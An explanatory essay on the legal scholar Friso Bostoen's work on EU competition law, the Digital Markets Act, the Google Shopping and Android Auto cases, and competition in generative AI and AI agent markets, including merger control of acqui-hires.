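# Friso Bostoen on competition law, the Digital Markets Act and AI markets

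## Bostoen's career and theory of platform power

Friso Bostoen is a legal scholar at Tilburg University in the Netherlands. He works on competition law (antitrust in the US), which keeps companies from using agreements, takeovers or market power to weaken the rivalry between them. He mainly studies online platforms, such as search engines, app stores and marketplaces, that connect businesses with their customers. Since 2024 he has also written about generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, and AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for a user with little supervision. This work builds on his earlier ideas about how platforms gain power over the businesses that depend on them and what European law can do when platforms misuse that power.

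Bostoen studied law at KU Leuven in Belgium until 2016 and completed a Master of Laws at Harvard in 2019 as a Fulbright scholar. He finished a doctorate at Leuven in 2021, spent 2022–23 as a Max Weber Fellow at the European University Institute, and has been an assistant professor at Tilburg University since May 2023. He edits the CoRe Blog on competition law and hosts the podcast Monopoly Attack. His thesis won the 2022 Concurrences Ph.D. Award in Law and came out in 2023 as the book *Abuse of Platform Power*.

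### Article 102: one prohibition, two tests

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids a firm in a dominant position to abuse it. An authority has to prove both the dominance and the abuse. Dominance means, roughly, enough power in a market to act without much regard for rivals or customers. To show that Google was dominant, the European Commission (the EU's executive and its main competition enforcer) cited the company's very high and stable share of searches, the barriers facing new search engines, and the small number of people who use more than one search engine.

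Dominance itself is legal. In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2024), which ended the Google Shopping case, the Court of Justice of the EU stated that Article 102 is not meant to stop a firm from winning a market on its merits or to keep less efficient competitors alive. Abuse is conduct that departs from "competition on the merits" and has the actual or potential effect of excluding equally efficient rivals or hindering their growth, whether in the dominated market or a neighbouring one. Abuse can be found before rivals have been driven out if there is concrete evidence that the conduct is capable of excluding them.

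A much stricter test applies to complaints that a dominant firm won't let a rival use something it owns. In the leading case, Bronner (1998), an Austrian newspaper publisher wanted a bigger competitor's home-delivery network to carry its paper. Under Bronner, a firm that built infrastructure for its own business may refuse to share it unless the refusal is likely to eliminate all competition from the firm that asks, the refusal has no objective justification, and the infrastructure is indispensable, meaning that it has no actual or potential substitute.

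The Bronner test is stricter because an order to share forces a company into a contract it does not want, over property it paid for. Where a dominant firm has already let rivals in and then treats them unfairly, a court only has to change the terms. Indispensability is then no longer required, though it still makes harm more likely. Much platform litigation is about which test applies, because a complainant with a workable alternative loses under Bronner but may well win under the general test.

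### The Digital Markets Act

The European Union's *Digital Markets Act* (DMA, 2022) avoids most of that argument by imposing fixed duties in advance on companies that the Commission has designated as "gatekeepers". It covers ten kinds of "core platform service": online intermediation (including marketplaces and app stores), search engines, social networks, video-sharing platforms, messaging services, operating systems, web browsers, virtual assistants, cloud computing and online advertising.

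A gatekeeper has to meet three criteria. Proving them from scratch would be as slow as an Article 102 case, so each criterion is presumed met when a company reaches set numerical thresholds.

| Criterion | What creates the presumption |
|---|---|
| A significant impact on the EU's internal market | At least €7.5 billion in annual EU revenue in each of the last three financial years, or an average market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same core platform service in at least three member states |
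| A core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or foreseeably soon | Those same user numbers in each of the last three financial years |

The thresholds are not conclusive. A company above all of them can argue that, exceptionally, it still fails the underlying criteria. The Commission can also designate a company below them after investigating factors such as network effects and how hard users find it to switch. Designation applies to particular services, so Google can be a gatekeeper for one product and not for another.

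Ordinarily, the company has two months to notify the Commission, which then has 45 working days to designate it, and the duties apply six months later. Bostoen (2023), in *Understanding the Digital Markets Act*, traces much of the Act's design to a "need for speed". The Act uses thresholds instead of a close study of the market and a list of dos and don'ts instead of proof of harmful effects, and it removes most of a company's chance to justify its conduct.

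Bostoen is not wholly persuaded by the DMA. He reads competition law's record in digital markets as one of slow cases and weak remedies, but he thinks the substance of Article 102 looked flexible enough to deal with platforms. The DMA fixes the slowness and at best eases the remedy problem. It also takes away justifications, which means trusting the Commission to use its discretion sensibly, and he understands why some people would rather not. He finds the Act's official goals, "fairness" and "contestability", underdefined, and restates them to fit his own theory as protecting competition among the businesses on a platform and promoting competition between platforms.

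### How a platform turns on its suppliers

The argument of *Abuse of Platform Power* begins with how platforms grow. A platform serves at least two groups, and each attracts the other. More shoppers attract more merchants, who attract more shoppers. Economists call this an indirect network effect. Platforms also learn from their data, and serving one more user costs them almost nothing. Together, these advantages can widen a small lead until one company has most of the market, which gives platforms a good reason to pursue growth before profit.

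Many platforms fail, but those that succeed tend to start making and selling their own products. A marketplace that hosts battery sellers, for example, brings out its own batteries. In an introduction adapted for the website ProMarket, Bostoen argues that this vertical integration explains why a platform would hurt suppliers who bring in customers and pay it commissions. The platform now competes with some of them and may gain the sales they lose. Because it controls which suppliers appear and where, it can delist a competitor or, less conspicuously, bury its products in the search results.

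Bostoen is right to say only that integration "may" create the motive for exclusion. A platform that drives off good suppliers loses their commissions and becomes a worse place to shop, so exclusion will not always be profitable. Some of his evidence is also weaker than it first looks. Nine in ten businesses that answered a 2016 public consultation were unhappy with their relations with platforms, but unhappy businesses are the most likely to answer. Modern competition law is mainly concerned with harm to consumers, and there he finds that the same conduct can lower prices but hamper innovation, or raise quality but narrow choice.

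### Sorting the conduct, and the tests

In *Abuse of Platform Power*, Bostoen distinguishes four kinds of conduct that people often lump together as platform abuse: excluding suppliers who rely on the platform, excluding rival platforms, exploiting users, and appropriating what others have made. The book is about the first, which he calls intra-platform exclusion.

The usual legal term for that is leveraging, the use of power in one market to gain an advantage in another. Bostoen thinks the term explains the mechanism well but works badly as a legal category, because it covers several different abuses, each with its own test. He therefore examines those abuses separately.

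Tying, where a firm makes one product available only together with another, requires two separate products and an analysis of whether the tie shuts rivals out. For refusal to supply, Bostoen distinguishes a first-time refusal from the disruption of an existing relationship. The difference matters on a platform because a supplier may have built its business around access it already had. In a margin squeeze, the dominant firm charges rivals so much for an input, and so little for its own finished product, that an equally efficient rival cannot make a profit. The same question arises when an app store takes a commission from a music service that competes with its own, and Apple Music is one of his case studies.

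Even after he has updated these categories for platforms, some harmful conduct fits none of them. A search engine that pushes a competitor to the fourth page, for example, is neither tying products nor refusing to supply. He therefore proposes a new form of abuse, "disruptive discrimination". It combines the rule against treating trading partners unequally, applied to matters other than price, with older, rather neglected case law on firms that disrupt supply to those who depend on them. One attraction of the idea is that it confines the strict Bronner test to the conduct it was designed for. He titles a passage on the test "Bronner's Expansionist Tendencies", which suggests he disapproves of its spread to other conduct.

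Bostoen describes platforms as "private regulators" that have to govern what happens on them, and he accepts four main justifications for their conduct: reducing search and transaction costs, keeping the platform financially viable, maintaining the quality of its users, and protecting their security and privacy. An app store that removes a competitor's app because it steals passwords has done nothing wrong, even if the removal also helps the store's own product.

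### Rules set in advance

The last part of the book moves from Article 102 to rules that bind platforms in advance. Bostoen says he aims to show the trade-offs in each type of rule, using the DMA as an illustration. The theory of means and motive makes those trade-offs easier to see.

A non-discrimination rule limits how a platform may treat its suppliers but lets it keep competing with them. The platform still has a motive to favour its own products, so somebody has to keep checking the rankings. Structural separation, which Bostoen treats as another route to non-discrimination, bars the platform from competing with its suppliers. This removes the motive, but also whatever consumers gained from the integration. Portability lets users take their data elsewhere, and interoperability lets other services exchange data or messages with the platform. Both target the platform's dominance by making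 it easier to leave. Forced access raises the concerns about property and contract that led to Bronner. Break-up is the most drastic option and the hardest to reverse. Merger control comes earlier than any of these, since it can stop a platform from buying a rival or a business that competes with its suppliers.

Ribera Martínez's *Book Review* (2023), on the Kluwer Competition Law Blog, warmly praised the book, especially for bringing in research on business strategy that competition lawyers tend to ignore. Ribera Martínez had reservations about the book's last part, finding it cautious, "less proactive" and the most theoretical. According to the review, Bostoen presents platform regulation there as an intricate exercise that can backfire if lawmakers take it too far. The criticism is fair. The DMA was already law when the book appeared, yet the book sets out the possible remedies without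 telling readers which to choose. Bostoen's article on the DMA, published a month earlier, comes closer to taking a position.

### Google Shopping

The case that best tests the theory concerns Google's comparison shopping service, which gathers and ranks offers from online sellers. Google launched it in the United States in late 2002 and in parts of Europe about two years later, at first on a separate page called Froogle. Google then brought the product results onto its main results page, added pictures, and displayed them in eye-catching boxes. Competing comparison services could appear on that page only as plain blue links, which Google's ranking algorithms, including one named Panda, were prone to push down. Those algorithms did not apply to Google's own boxes.

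In June 2017 the Commission fined Google about €2.42 billion for this conduct in 13 countries. It objected to Google treating itself differently from its competitors, not to the boxes or the algorithms as such. The Commission reasoned that searchers mostly click on the first three to five results, and that a comparison service needs those visits because visitors attract merchants and merchants make the service more useful. Competing services got a large share of their traffic from Google and could not effectively replace it with advertising, apps or direct visits. A service that lost this traffic would also lose merchants and become less useful, which would drive away more visitors.

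What Google had done was clear, but lawyers disagreed about how to classify it legally, and Bostoen remarks that there were almost as many opinions as scholars. His *The General Court's Google Shopping Judgment* (2022) finds the Commission "at best ambiguous", alternating between leveraging and favouring. In November 2021 the General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld most of the Commission's decision and recast the abuse as discrimination, which he calls "a sensible choice". He was less happy with the "plus factors" that the judges added, among them natural monopoly (a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than several could), the resemblance of Google's results page to an essential facility, and Google's closing of a once open infrastructure. He thought some of these needed sharper definition and others should be dropped.

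On appeal, Google argued that Bronner should apply because the boxes were a separate facility that competitors wanted to enter, and that the Commission had never shown the boxes to be indispensable. The argument is clever, since almost any unequal treatment can be redescribed as a refusal to share the better treatment. The Court of Justice rejected it in September 2024. It held that Bronner did not apply because the boxes were part of the results page, competitors were already on that page, and the dispute was about the terms on which they appeared. The Court added that a dominant firm does not, as a general rule, commit an abuse by favouring its own products. Google's conduct fell outside competition on the merits because it combined promotion of its own service with demotion of competitors, in a market with high barriers to entry and with traffic that competitors could not replace.

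The judgment brings the law close to what Bostoen wanted. The Court accepted that discrimination was central to the case. It treated the lower court's remarks about Google's "superdominance" and its departure from openness as unnecessary to the result, without deciding whether they were right. But it still called the conduct an independent form of leveraging abuse, so leveraging, the broad category he had tried to break down, remains in use. In the journal European Papers, *Discriminatory Leveraging Plus* presents the judgment as making it possible to treat self-preferencing as an abuse in its own right, under certain conditions.

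The Court of Justice did not reconsider one of Bostoen's questions, whether Google's shopping boxes improved search by giving shoppers what they wanted sooner or worsened it by hiding services that had done the job better. Google told the Court that it could not show other companies' specialised results to the same standard as its own. The Court replied that this was a matter of fact, which an appeal on points of law cannot reopen. By then almost fourteen years had passed since the Commission opened its proceedings, and Bostoen notes that critics were already saying the remedy had changed little.

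### Android Auto and the open platform

Google Shopping left a gap. Those competitors were already on the platform. What about a company that the platform has never let in?

In 2018 the energy group Enel launched JuicePass, an Italian app for finding and booking charging points for electric cars. Enel asked Google to make it work with Android Auto, the system that puts phone apps on a car's dashboard screen. Google refused, saying that only media and messaging apps were compatible, apart from its own, because no template existed for other kinds of app. It later cited security and the cost of building a new template. Clifford Chance's *EU Court Rules* (2025) describes Google Maps as a potential competitor to JuicePass, so Google may also have had a competitive interest in refusing. Italy's competition authority fined Google more than €102 million, and an Italian court asked the Court of Justice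 how to apply Article 102.

In *Alphabet and Others* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU confined Bronner to infrastructure that a firm develops solely for its own business. Google had built Android Auto for other companies' apps as well. On the traditional view, Enel should have lost, because JuicePass worked on a phone, which made Android Auto hardly indispensable, and Enel already managed more than 60% of Italy's charging stations. Under the ruling, refusing access to such a platform can be an abuse even if the platform only makes an app more attractive to consumers, and even if the app and its competitors kept growing without it. Google could defend a refusal by showing that a template would endanger the platform's security or integrity, or was technically impossible. Otherwise it had to build one within a reasonable time, in return for appropriate payment where the circumstances called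 for it. Italy's highest administrative court later upheld the decision to fine Google, according to Conventus Law's *Italy*.

The result goes beyond Bostoen's distinction between disrupting supply and refusing it for the first time. JuicePass had no existing access, and the decisive fact was that Google had opened the platform to others. According to a summary in the trade publication PYMNTS, the competition scholar Pablo Ibáñez Colomo says this greatly narrows the old refusal cases, well beyond digital markets. The law firm Van Bael & Bellis (2025) adds that the required analysis of effects can now be cursory.

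The title of Bird & Bird's *Android Auto* raises the risk that the ruling will reward companies for keeping their platforms closed, since a company that keeps its platform entirely to itself still enjoys Bronner's protection. Bostoen's account of growth suggests a partial answer. A young platform that needs outside suppliers to attract users cannot easily stay closed, though its owner may be tempted to close it later. The case also shows why Article 102 still matters alongside the DMA. Google was a gatekeeper for other services, but Bird & Bird point out that its designation did not cover Android Auto, so the DMA did not apply.

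### Power over more than markets

The work described so far concerns only harm to competition. In *A typology of platform power and its regulation* (2026), Inge Graef and Bostoen, colleagues at Tilburg, take a broader view and distinguish three kinds of platform power. Power over markets affects competition and innovation; power over individuals affects workers, business users and consumers; and power over society includes influence on politics and public opinion, as well as the spread of platforms into fields such as health and education that public bodies used to dominate.

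The typology shows that the earlier book covers only part of platform power. It classifies a merchant that a marketplace ranks very low in two ways, as a competitor whose exclusion may damage a market and as a business user with its own interests. Article 102 deals mainly with the merchant as a competitor. Neither Article 102 nor the DMA was designed for a platform that shapes what voters read.

Graef and Bostoen conclude that EU law still has gaps despite the recent legislation. Enforcement is long and complicated, as it was in Google Shopping, and platforms' power over society gets relatively little attention. Instead of another statute, they suggest gathering the rules on platforms into a more focused framework, giving enforcement to a single regulator, or both. A single regulator might well reduce duplication, but it would also concentrate a great deal of discretion in one office. Bostoen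 had written in his article on the DMA that some people were right to be uneasy about this.

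## The 2024 debate on intervening in generative AI markets

Until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, competition lawyers who wrote about AI mostly meant pricing algorithms, the software that sellers use to track and match each other's prices. Bostoen's *Artificial Intelligence and Competition Law*, a chapter written for a Cambridge handbook, belongs to that earlier literature. It came out in February 2025, but he had updated it only to January 2023 and left out generative AI. He is concerned that algorithms can help sellers keep prices high. He cites a study in which petrol stations in German towns with only two competing stations raised their margins by 28% when both adopted pricing software, and not at all when only one did. The law works well when people agree on a price and use software to carry out the deal. It is harder to apply when separate algorithms, each programmed to maximise profit,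 arrive at high prices by themselves, because the EU ban on restrictive agreements (Article 101) requires an agreement of some kind.

Generative AI raised the question of when to intervene. In January 2024 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider adding generative AI to the DMA's list of core platform services. That same month the Commission invited comments on competition in the field. It received about 120 on generative AI, according to its *Competition in Generative AI and Virtual Worlds* (2024). Bostoen joined the debate with Anouk van der Veer, then a doctoral candidate at the European University Institute.

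### Rivals that need each other

In *Two Views on Regulating Competition in Generative AI*, Van der Veer and Bostoen (2024) divide the industry into four layers. The first is infrastructure, which consists of chips, cloud computing and data. Developers use it to train the second layer, foundation models, which are large AI models that others can build on. The third layer is applications, which bring those models to users. Users are the fourth layer, and their activity helps improve the models.

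OpenAI is their example. It trained GPT-4, then its latest model, on Microsoft's Azure cloud, which ran on Nvidia's chips. Outside developers could build products on GPT-4 through an API, an interface that lets one program call on another. But OpenAI also had its own application, ChatGPT, so it both supplied other businesses and competed with them, a position that Bostoen's book warned about. OpenAI had already made some start-ups' products redundant by adding functions to ChatGPT.

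Companies also depended on each other across the layers. Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI. Amazon had put $4 billion and Google $2 billion into Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, although Google had a competing model, Gemini. The start-ups needed computing power they could not afford to build, and the large companies wanted good models for their products. Van der Veer and Bostoen borrow the business term "co-opetition" for this mix of competing and cooperating.

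They saw dynamic competition, in which companies challenge each other with new products more than with lower prices, and did not think competition had suffered. ChatGPT had revived competition in search, a market that many people had considered dormant. Google and others responded by improving their own models and funding models built by others.

### Acting early or waiting

The case for acting early rests largely on regret over acting too late in earlier digital markets. Google dominated search from the early 2000s, but investigations did not begin until 2010, and the Google Shopping decision came only in 2017, when its position was already very hard to dislodge. In mobile operating systems, fierce competition similarly gave way to one or two winners. Google's Android was the open alternative to Apple's closed system but later became more closed. Van der Veer and Bostoen ask what would happen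 if Meta did the same with Llama, the freely available model that spared smaller companies the cost of training their own.

They also make a less familiar argument. The companies that won the previous round of competition in technology, such as Google and Amazon, seemed to be winning in AI too. If AI mainly improves established companies' products, there is less disruption for regulation to hinder, and regulation may even make room for some. But the argument relied on about a year of evidence, and newcomers rarely displace large companies that fast.

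On the other side, authorities were still learning how the technology worked, and a bad rule could harm competition among AI models and the competition those models had started elsewhere. Compliance could also take money that small companies would otherwise spend on new products. In the case for intervention, van der Veer and Bostoen point out that this concern applies more to regulation in general than to the DMA, which binds only the largest companies.

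They also expected cheap, small models to keep the market open. Researchers at Stanford had built one called Alpaca for less than $600 that performed similarly to GPT-3.5, and a Google employee worried in a leaked memo that outsiders were doing in weeks, for $100, what took Google months and $10 million. These figures understate the cost of building such models. The Stanford team started from Meta's Llama and trained it further on answers generated by an OpenAI model, so the $600 covered only the last step of a much more expensive process. Alpaca was therefore stronger evidence that Meta's openness mattered than that a start-up could do without a large company's help.

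Van der Veer and Bostoen's argument from experience is stronger. The DMA drew on years of cases against search engines, app stores and marketplaces, but nobody had yet opened an abuse-of-dominance case about generative AI. They also noted that generative AI services were too new to meet the Act's three-year threshold for an entrenched position. In January 2024, only OpenAI's image generator DALL-E had existed that long. They somewhat overstated the obstacle, because the Commission can designate a company that falls short of the threshold. ChatGPT had also existed for three years by November 2025.

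Van der Veer and Bostoen concluded that authorities should study the industry and enforce existing competition law if familiar problems appeared. Their example was input foreclosure, in which a company shuts out rivals by denying them something they need, such as computing power. They thought it premature to apply the DMA, writing that "at present, the mistake would be one of regulating too early." Their position is milder than the phrase "against intervention" suggests, but it relies on authorities acting quickly under Article 102, and the search cases give little reason to expect that.

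In a follow-up that May, the two separated three questions that participants in the debate had tended to conflate: whether the market was heading towards a few dominant ecosystems, when to act, and whether existing law was enough or the market needed a tailored instrument. Someone could expect a concentrated market and still think Article 102 was sufficient.

### When open platforms close

The economist James Bessen had argued that disruption has declined because companies are closed, not simply because they are big. In *Not "big is bad" but "closed is bad"?*, Bostoen, Montero Santos and van der Veer (2024) reply that neither diagnosis takes dynamic competition fully into account. Using generative AI as a case study, they examine three ways of opening companies up, all of which EU policy was adopting: breaking the ties between products, making systems interoperable and forcing companies to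 share data. They accept that each can make sense in particular circumstances, but warn against underestimating the conceptual and practical difficulties.

In *Platforms' Treacherous Turn* (2023), Bostoen and Petit had already proposed a rule for one kind of closing, in which platforms attract users with generous terms and reverse them once leaving has become difficult. Google, for instance, let app makers such as Spotify take payments outside its Play Store for a decade, then demanded a share of all in-app purchases. The economic harm arises when a platform changes its terms on its own initiative and leaves users worse off, with no gain in quality or quantity to make up for it.

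Bostoen and Petit argue that competition law handles this badly because the rules on refusing supply protect a dominant company's competitors, while the main victims here are its customers and suppliers. European authorities can also act against unfair prices and terms, but they seldom do because they don't want to become price regulators. Under the proposed rule, a claimant would have to show that the platform has market power. The platform could then defend itself with a business justification, but only if no other explanation for the change was plausible. For example, inflation might excuse a price rise, but not one above the rate of inflation.

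If the defence failed, existing users would keep their old terms, but the platform could set new ones for newcomers. *Antitrust rules and remedies against platforms' treacherous turns* (2024), the longer version in the European Law Journal, keeps both the rule and this freeze on existing users' terms. The remedy is ingenious because it rewards people who took a chance on a young platform without permanently locking the platform into one business model. However, a platform that expects such a freeze may offer less generous terms at the start.

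Bostoen and Petit take their examples from streaming, app stores and social media, not AI. Their rule would suit a start-up that has built its product around a model's API and then finds the terms changed. It is much less suited to open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. The Centre for Future Generations' *Towards European open digital ecosystems* points out that a developer cannot recall weights after releasing them, so a company that built on an open model can keep the version it has. If the developer changes course, the company loses the next version, and a freeze on old terms would not obviously entitle it to that.

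### The market two years later

Küsters and Kullas (2026) provide a useful check in *Competition at Risk in Generative AI Markets*. In January 2026, they revisited the more pessimistic forecast they had made in March 2024 for the German think tank cep.

| Part of the market | Their view in March 2024 | Their view in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | No immediate problem, but exclusive licences need watching | Concern slightly higher, still moderate |
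| Computing power | The most worrying part | Concern still high; Nvidia stronger |
| Foundation models | One or a few companies likely to take most of the market | Concern much lower; several strong competitors |
| Applications and services | Early signs of risk | Concern higher |

The row on foundation models supports van der Veer and Bostoen. In early 2024, versions of GPT-4 dominated a popular chatbot ranking; by November 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were all competing at the top. Küsters and Kullas put Claude's share of the AI coding market at 42%, twice OpenAI's, though the figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic. On some benchmarks, the performance gap between open-weight and closed models shrank from 8% to 1.7% in a year.

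Open models are still available, but the leading suppliers have changed. Llama 4 disappointed many observers, while the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen pulled ahead. A study of 2.2 billion downloads, which Küsters and Kullas cite, found that China's share passed that of the United States for the first time in 2025. DeepSeek reported spending just $5.6 million to train the model behind R1, excluding earlier research and experiments. Smaller companies can therefore still build on open models, but they now depend on Chinese labs continuing to publish them, much as they once depended on Meta.

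Good alternatives don't help much if users don't switch to them. In another study that Küsters and Kullas discuss, closed models accounted for 80% of usage on the OpenRouter service, though they cost six times as much as open ones on average. The study estimated that users gave up $24.8 billion in savings in 2025. Habit and brand loyalty may partly explain why users stayed with closed models, as may qualities that benchmarks miss, such as reliability. OpenRouter handles only about 1% of the market.

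The case for waiting looks weakest for computing power. Van der Veer and Bostoen had suggested that competition among models would spread to the cloud market as cloud companies competed for the best developers. This happened to some extent. OpenAI signed a large cloud contract with Oracle, Microsoft began offering Claude to its business customers, and specialists such as CoreWeave entered the market. But Amazon, Microsoft and Google still held 63% of the world's cloud infrastructure market in mid-2025, and Nvidia sold at least 80% of AI chips. Google's chips are the most credible alternative, but switching is expensive for developers who have written their software around Nvidia's tools. Electricity has become another bottleneck, since few companies can secure enough of it for the largest data centres.

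Others see little reason for concern. *The Case Against Preemptive Antitrust in the Generative Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem* argues that capable newcomers can generally obtain money, chips, cloud services, data and models, and that alliances with large companies look like an efficient way to combine these inputs. The consultancy RBB wrote *Prompt (market) response* (2025) for an industry association whose members include some of the largest technology companies, and found no current evidence that fears of concentration would come true. Barnett (2026), in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy*, objects to regulators opening investigations before they can identify significant harm.

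Küsters and Kullas consider a version of this objection associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek. It holds that if newcomers such as DeepSeek can upset the market, regulators should leave it alone because they cannot know in advance what competition will reveal. Küsters and Kullas reply that competition between models is so vigorous because several companies could still get chips, data and skilled staff, and that this may not last. Their reply is persuasive about chips and power, but it is a weaker argument for placing chatbots under fixed rules, which was the question in 2024.

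In December 2025 the Commission opened two AI-related antitrust investigations within five days. One concerned Meta's exclusion of competing AI assistants from its WhatsApp Business tools, and the other Google's use of publishers' and YouTube creators' content for AI. The investigations broadly match van der Veer and Bostoen's earlier recommendation of case-by-case enforcement once a recognisable problem appeared.

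### When a partnership becomes a merger

Optimists and pessimists often point to the same deals. Anthropic obtained computing power through investments by Amazon and Google, which optimists can take as evidence that start-ups can get what they need, and pessimists as evidence that they can get it only from their competitors. Bruegel (2024), a Brussels think tank, thought that start-ups needed such agreements and that policymakers had few effective tools to address any harm. The form of an investment can also tie the partners together. Much of Microsoft's early investment in OpenAI consisted of credits for Azure, which OpenAI could spend only with Microsoft.

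Merger control, the review of deals that give one company control or influence over another, is one possible tool. *Two Views* mentions that the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) was examining whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI amounted to a merger, but offers no answer. The CMA closed the case in March 2025. It believed that Microsoft had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019, but found that this had not grown into de facto control. Under UK law, continuing influence does not create a new merger unless it rises to a higher level of control.

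### Microsoft and Inflection

On 19 March 2024, a month after *Two Views* appeared, Microsoft announced that it had hired several people from Inflection, a start-up with a chatbot called Pi. It had in fact hired almost the whole team, including the co-founders Mustafa Suleyman and Karén Simonyan. Microsoft also took a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's technology and reportedly paid the company $650 million (Silicon UK, *Microsoft's Hiring Of Inflection AI Staff Does Not Meet EU Merger Thresholds*, 2024). Inflection continued as a smaller company with more modest plans. People in the industry call this kind of deal an acqui-hire.

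Bostoen does not seem to have written separately about acqui-hires. He sets merger control aside in a footnote to his Cambridge chapter, and his recent press comments listed by Tilburg University are about other matters, such as a possible sale of Google's Chrome browser. The deal is still relevant to the argument he makes with van der Veer, because their advice to rely on existing law assumes that existing law can be applied to the conduct.

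In the UK, hiring a team could fall under merger control. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* explains that an "enterprise" means a business's activities, whatever their legal form. AI products become outdated quickly, so the people who can develop them are the core of the business, and the CMA considered that a team with the right know-how might count as an enterprise even without other assets. Microsoft had also obtained the technology, which let the team carry on with Inflection's plans.

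The CMA still needed a sufficient link to the UK. It found one by counting ChatGPT as Microsoft's product, which put Microsoft and Inflection's combined share of UK chatbot visits above 25%. Inflection contributed no more than five percentage points of that share.

The CMA then cleared the deal. Pi was about as capable as many of its competitors and more responsive to users' emotions, but it had not increased or kept its audience. Competitors saw it as little threat and could have copied its features if customers had wanted them. Inflection's plan to sell models to businesses was at an early stage, and no potential customer that had looked at its model found it more attractive than established products. The decision is reasonable on these facts, though a start-up's current audience is a poor predictor of what its team might build later.

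The European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger but never reviewed it. Inflection was too small to meet the EU's turnover thresholds, so seven member states had asked the Commission to review the deal under Article 22 of the EU Merger Regulation, which allows national authorities to refer deals to it. On 3 September 2024, in a case about the biotech companies Illumina and Grail, the Court of Justice held that a country cannot refer a deal that it has no power to review itself. All seven withdrew their requests. The Dutch authority, ACM, explained that the deal fell below the national thresholds and that it did not yet have the power to review deals below them.

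Germany came closer to being able to review Microsoft's deal with Inflection. *Microsoft/Inflection* (Becker, Bien and Doganoglu, 2025) recounts that German rules can cover an expensive takeover of a company with little revenue, and that Microsoft had paid enough to qualify. But Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few German users. Officials have since discussed counting the users a product is very likely to gain, which would suit start-ups better.

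After the Illumina ruling, the Commission withdrew its 2021 guidance on such referrals, as Plesner's *European Commission formally withdraws its 2021 Article 22 EUMR guidance* reports. Countries that can "call in" deals below their own thresholds can still refer them. *Decoding Competition Concerns in Generative AI* (Tyagi, 2025) describes how Italy used this power to bring Nvidia's purchase of Run:ai, a maker of software for managing AI chips, under review. The Commission cleared that deal. Whether the Commission can examine another deal like Inflection's may therefore depend on which national parliaments have given their authorities this power.

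Acqui-hires raise problems beyond jurisdiction. Microsoft maintained that hiring talent promotes competition and should not count as a merger, and blocking an acqui-hire means telling people they may not take a better job. Becker and colleagues suggest gentler remedies, such as making the buyer license what the new staff develop, lifting non-compete clauses or even lending some of the staff to a competitor for a few years. Lending staff would be difficult with people who had just chosen to work for Microsoft. Becker and colleagues also want authorities to consider the labour market, where the deal can remove one of the few employers competing for specialists.

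Authorities could also use Article 102. In Towercast, the Court of Justice confirmed that they can treat a takeover below the merger thresholds as an abuse of dominance. Becker and colleagues think this could become important for acqui-hires. However, it would work only against a buyer that was already dominant, and an authority might struggle to prove dominance in a market where the leading model keeps changing.

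## Whether the Digital Markets Act covers AI agents

*Two Views* dealt mainly with the companies that build AI models. In November 2024, Bostoen and Jan Krämer, a professor of information systems at the University of Passau in Germany, published *AI Agents and Ecosystems Contestability*, about products that use those models to act for people. They reviewed the EU's digital laws and found that none mentioned AI agents. The DMA's "virtual assistant" category seemed the closest fit, but they doubted that lawmakers had meant it to cover agents.

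By July 2025 most of that doubt had gone. In their report *Is the DMA Ready for Agentic AI?*, Bostoen and Krämer (2025) concluded that the Act was "surprisingly ready" and needed only a few amendments. That November, Bostoen gave a talk in Brussels titled *How future-proof is the DMA?* (2025). His article with Krämer in the Journal of Competition Law & Economics has the same title and, according to the University of Passau's *New Publication*, reaches the same conclusion as the report.

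The Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank whose members are regulators, companies and universities, published both the 2024 paper and the 2025 report. It says that five members supported or gave input to the 2025 project, namely the French, Greek and British communications regulators (Arcep, EETT and Ofcom), Meta, and the chipmaker Qualcomm. CERRE also says that its projects follow "the strictest academic independence", that these members bear no responsibility for the contents, and that the views are the authors' own. Meta's AI assistant reaches many people through phones that run Apple's or Google's software, so the report's focus on phone operating systems as the main danger suits Meta. Under the report's approach, however, the Commission could also designate Meta's assistant if it became important enough.

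### Agents shut out, and agents that shut others out

Suppose you see a sweater on a billboard and ask an agent to buy it and have it delivered when you are home. The agent needs access to your phone's camera, a browser or shopping app, a way to pay and your calendar. Apple or Google controls much of that access, and each has its own AI to promote. A company that controls something agents need, or the route by which they reach users, could keep competing agents out. Bostoen and Krämer call this risk foreclosure *of* an AI agent.

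AI agents need a foundation model, the data and computing power to train it, and access to features of the device. Developers could choose among several leading models in 2025, but a model's owner might later cut off or worsen access, as in the "treacherous turns" that Bostoen described with Petit. Training data may be a bigger obstacle, because more websites now block the software that collects it, and companies with private collections, such as Google with YouTube, are unlikely to share them. Agents also need to reach users, and a phone maker can pre-install its own agent, make it the default, or take money to favour another company's, as Samsung did when Google paid it to pre-install Gemini. App makers also have reason not to cooperate with agents. A delivery service such as DoorDash, for example, loses much of its influence over customers if they can tell an agent to order a pizza.

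The other risk is foreclosure *by* an AI agent. If an agent becomes important enough, its provider can steer users' demand towards its own services or towards businesses that pay it. This resembles Google Shopping but would be harder to notice. Someone using a search engine can see which product is at the top and scroll past it, whereas an agent may choose the shop without showing the alternatives. Bostoen and Krämer think the danger is greatest when the agent is free, because its provider has to earn money from somebody else.

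Bostoen and Krämer consider the exclusion of agents a more immediate concern than exclusion by agents. That order seems right. They acknowledge that voice assistants such as Amazon's Alexa did not become gatekeepers for shopping, although scholars had warned that they would. They find the fear more realistic for agents, which can do much more, but their mid-2025 analysis relied mostly on prototypes.

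Their prediction depends partly on user data. Google's search engine improved as people clicked on results, which attracted more people. Some scholars doubt that chatbots benefit from a similar loop, because developers train the models beforehand and the models do not learn from each conversation. Bostoen and Krämer expect the loop to be stronger for agents. Developers increasingly improve AI through reinforcement learning, which rewards good results and penalises bad ones. They use feedback from users to train a second model, which can assess far more results than people could. More feedback brings its assessments closer to what users want, which improves the agent. Records of real conversations also help, since public datasets often don't match the tasks an agent has to perform.

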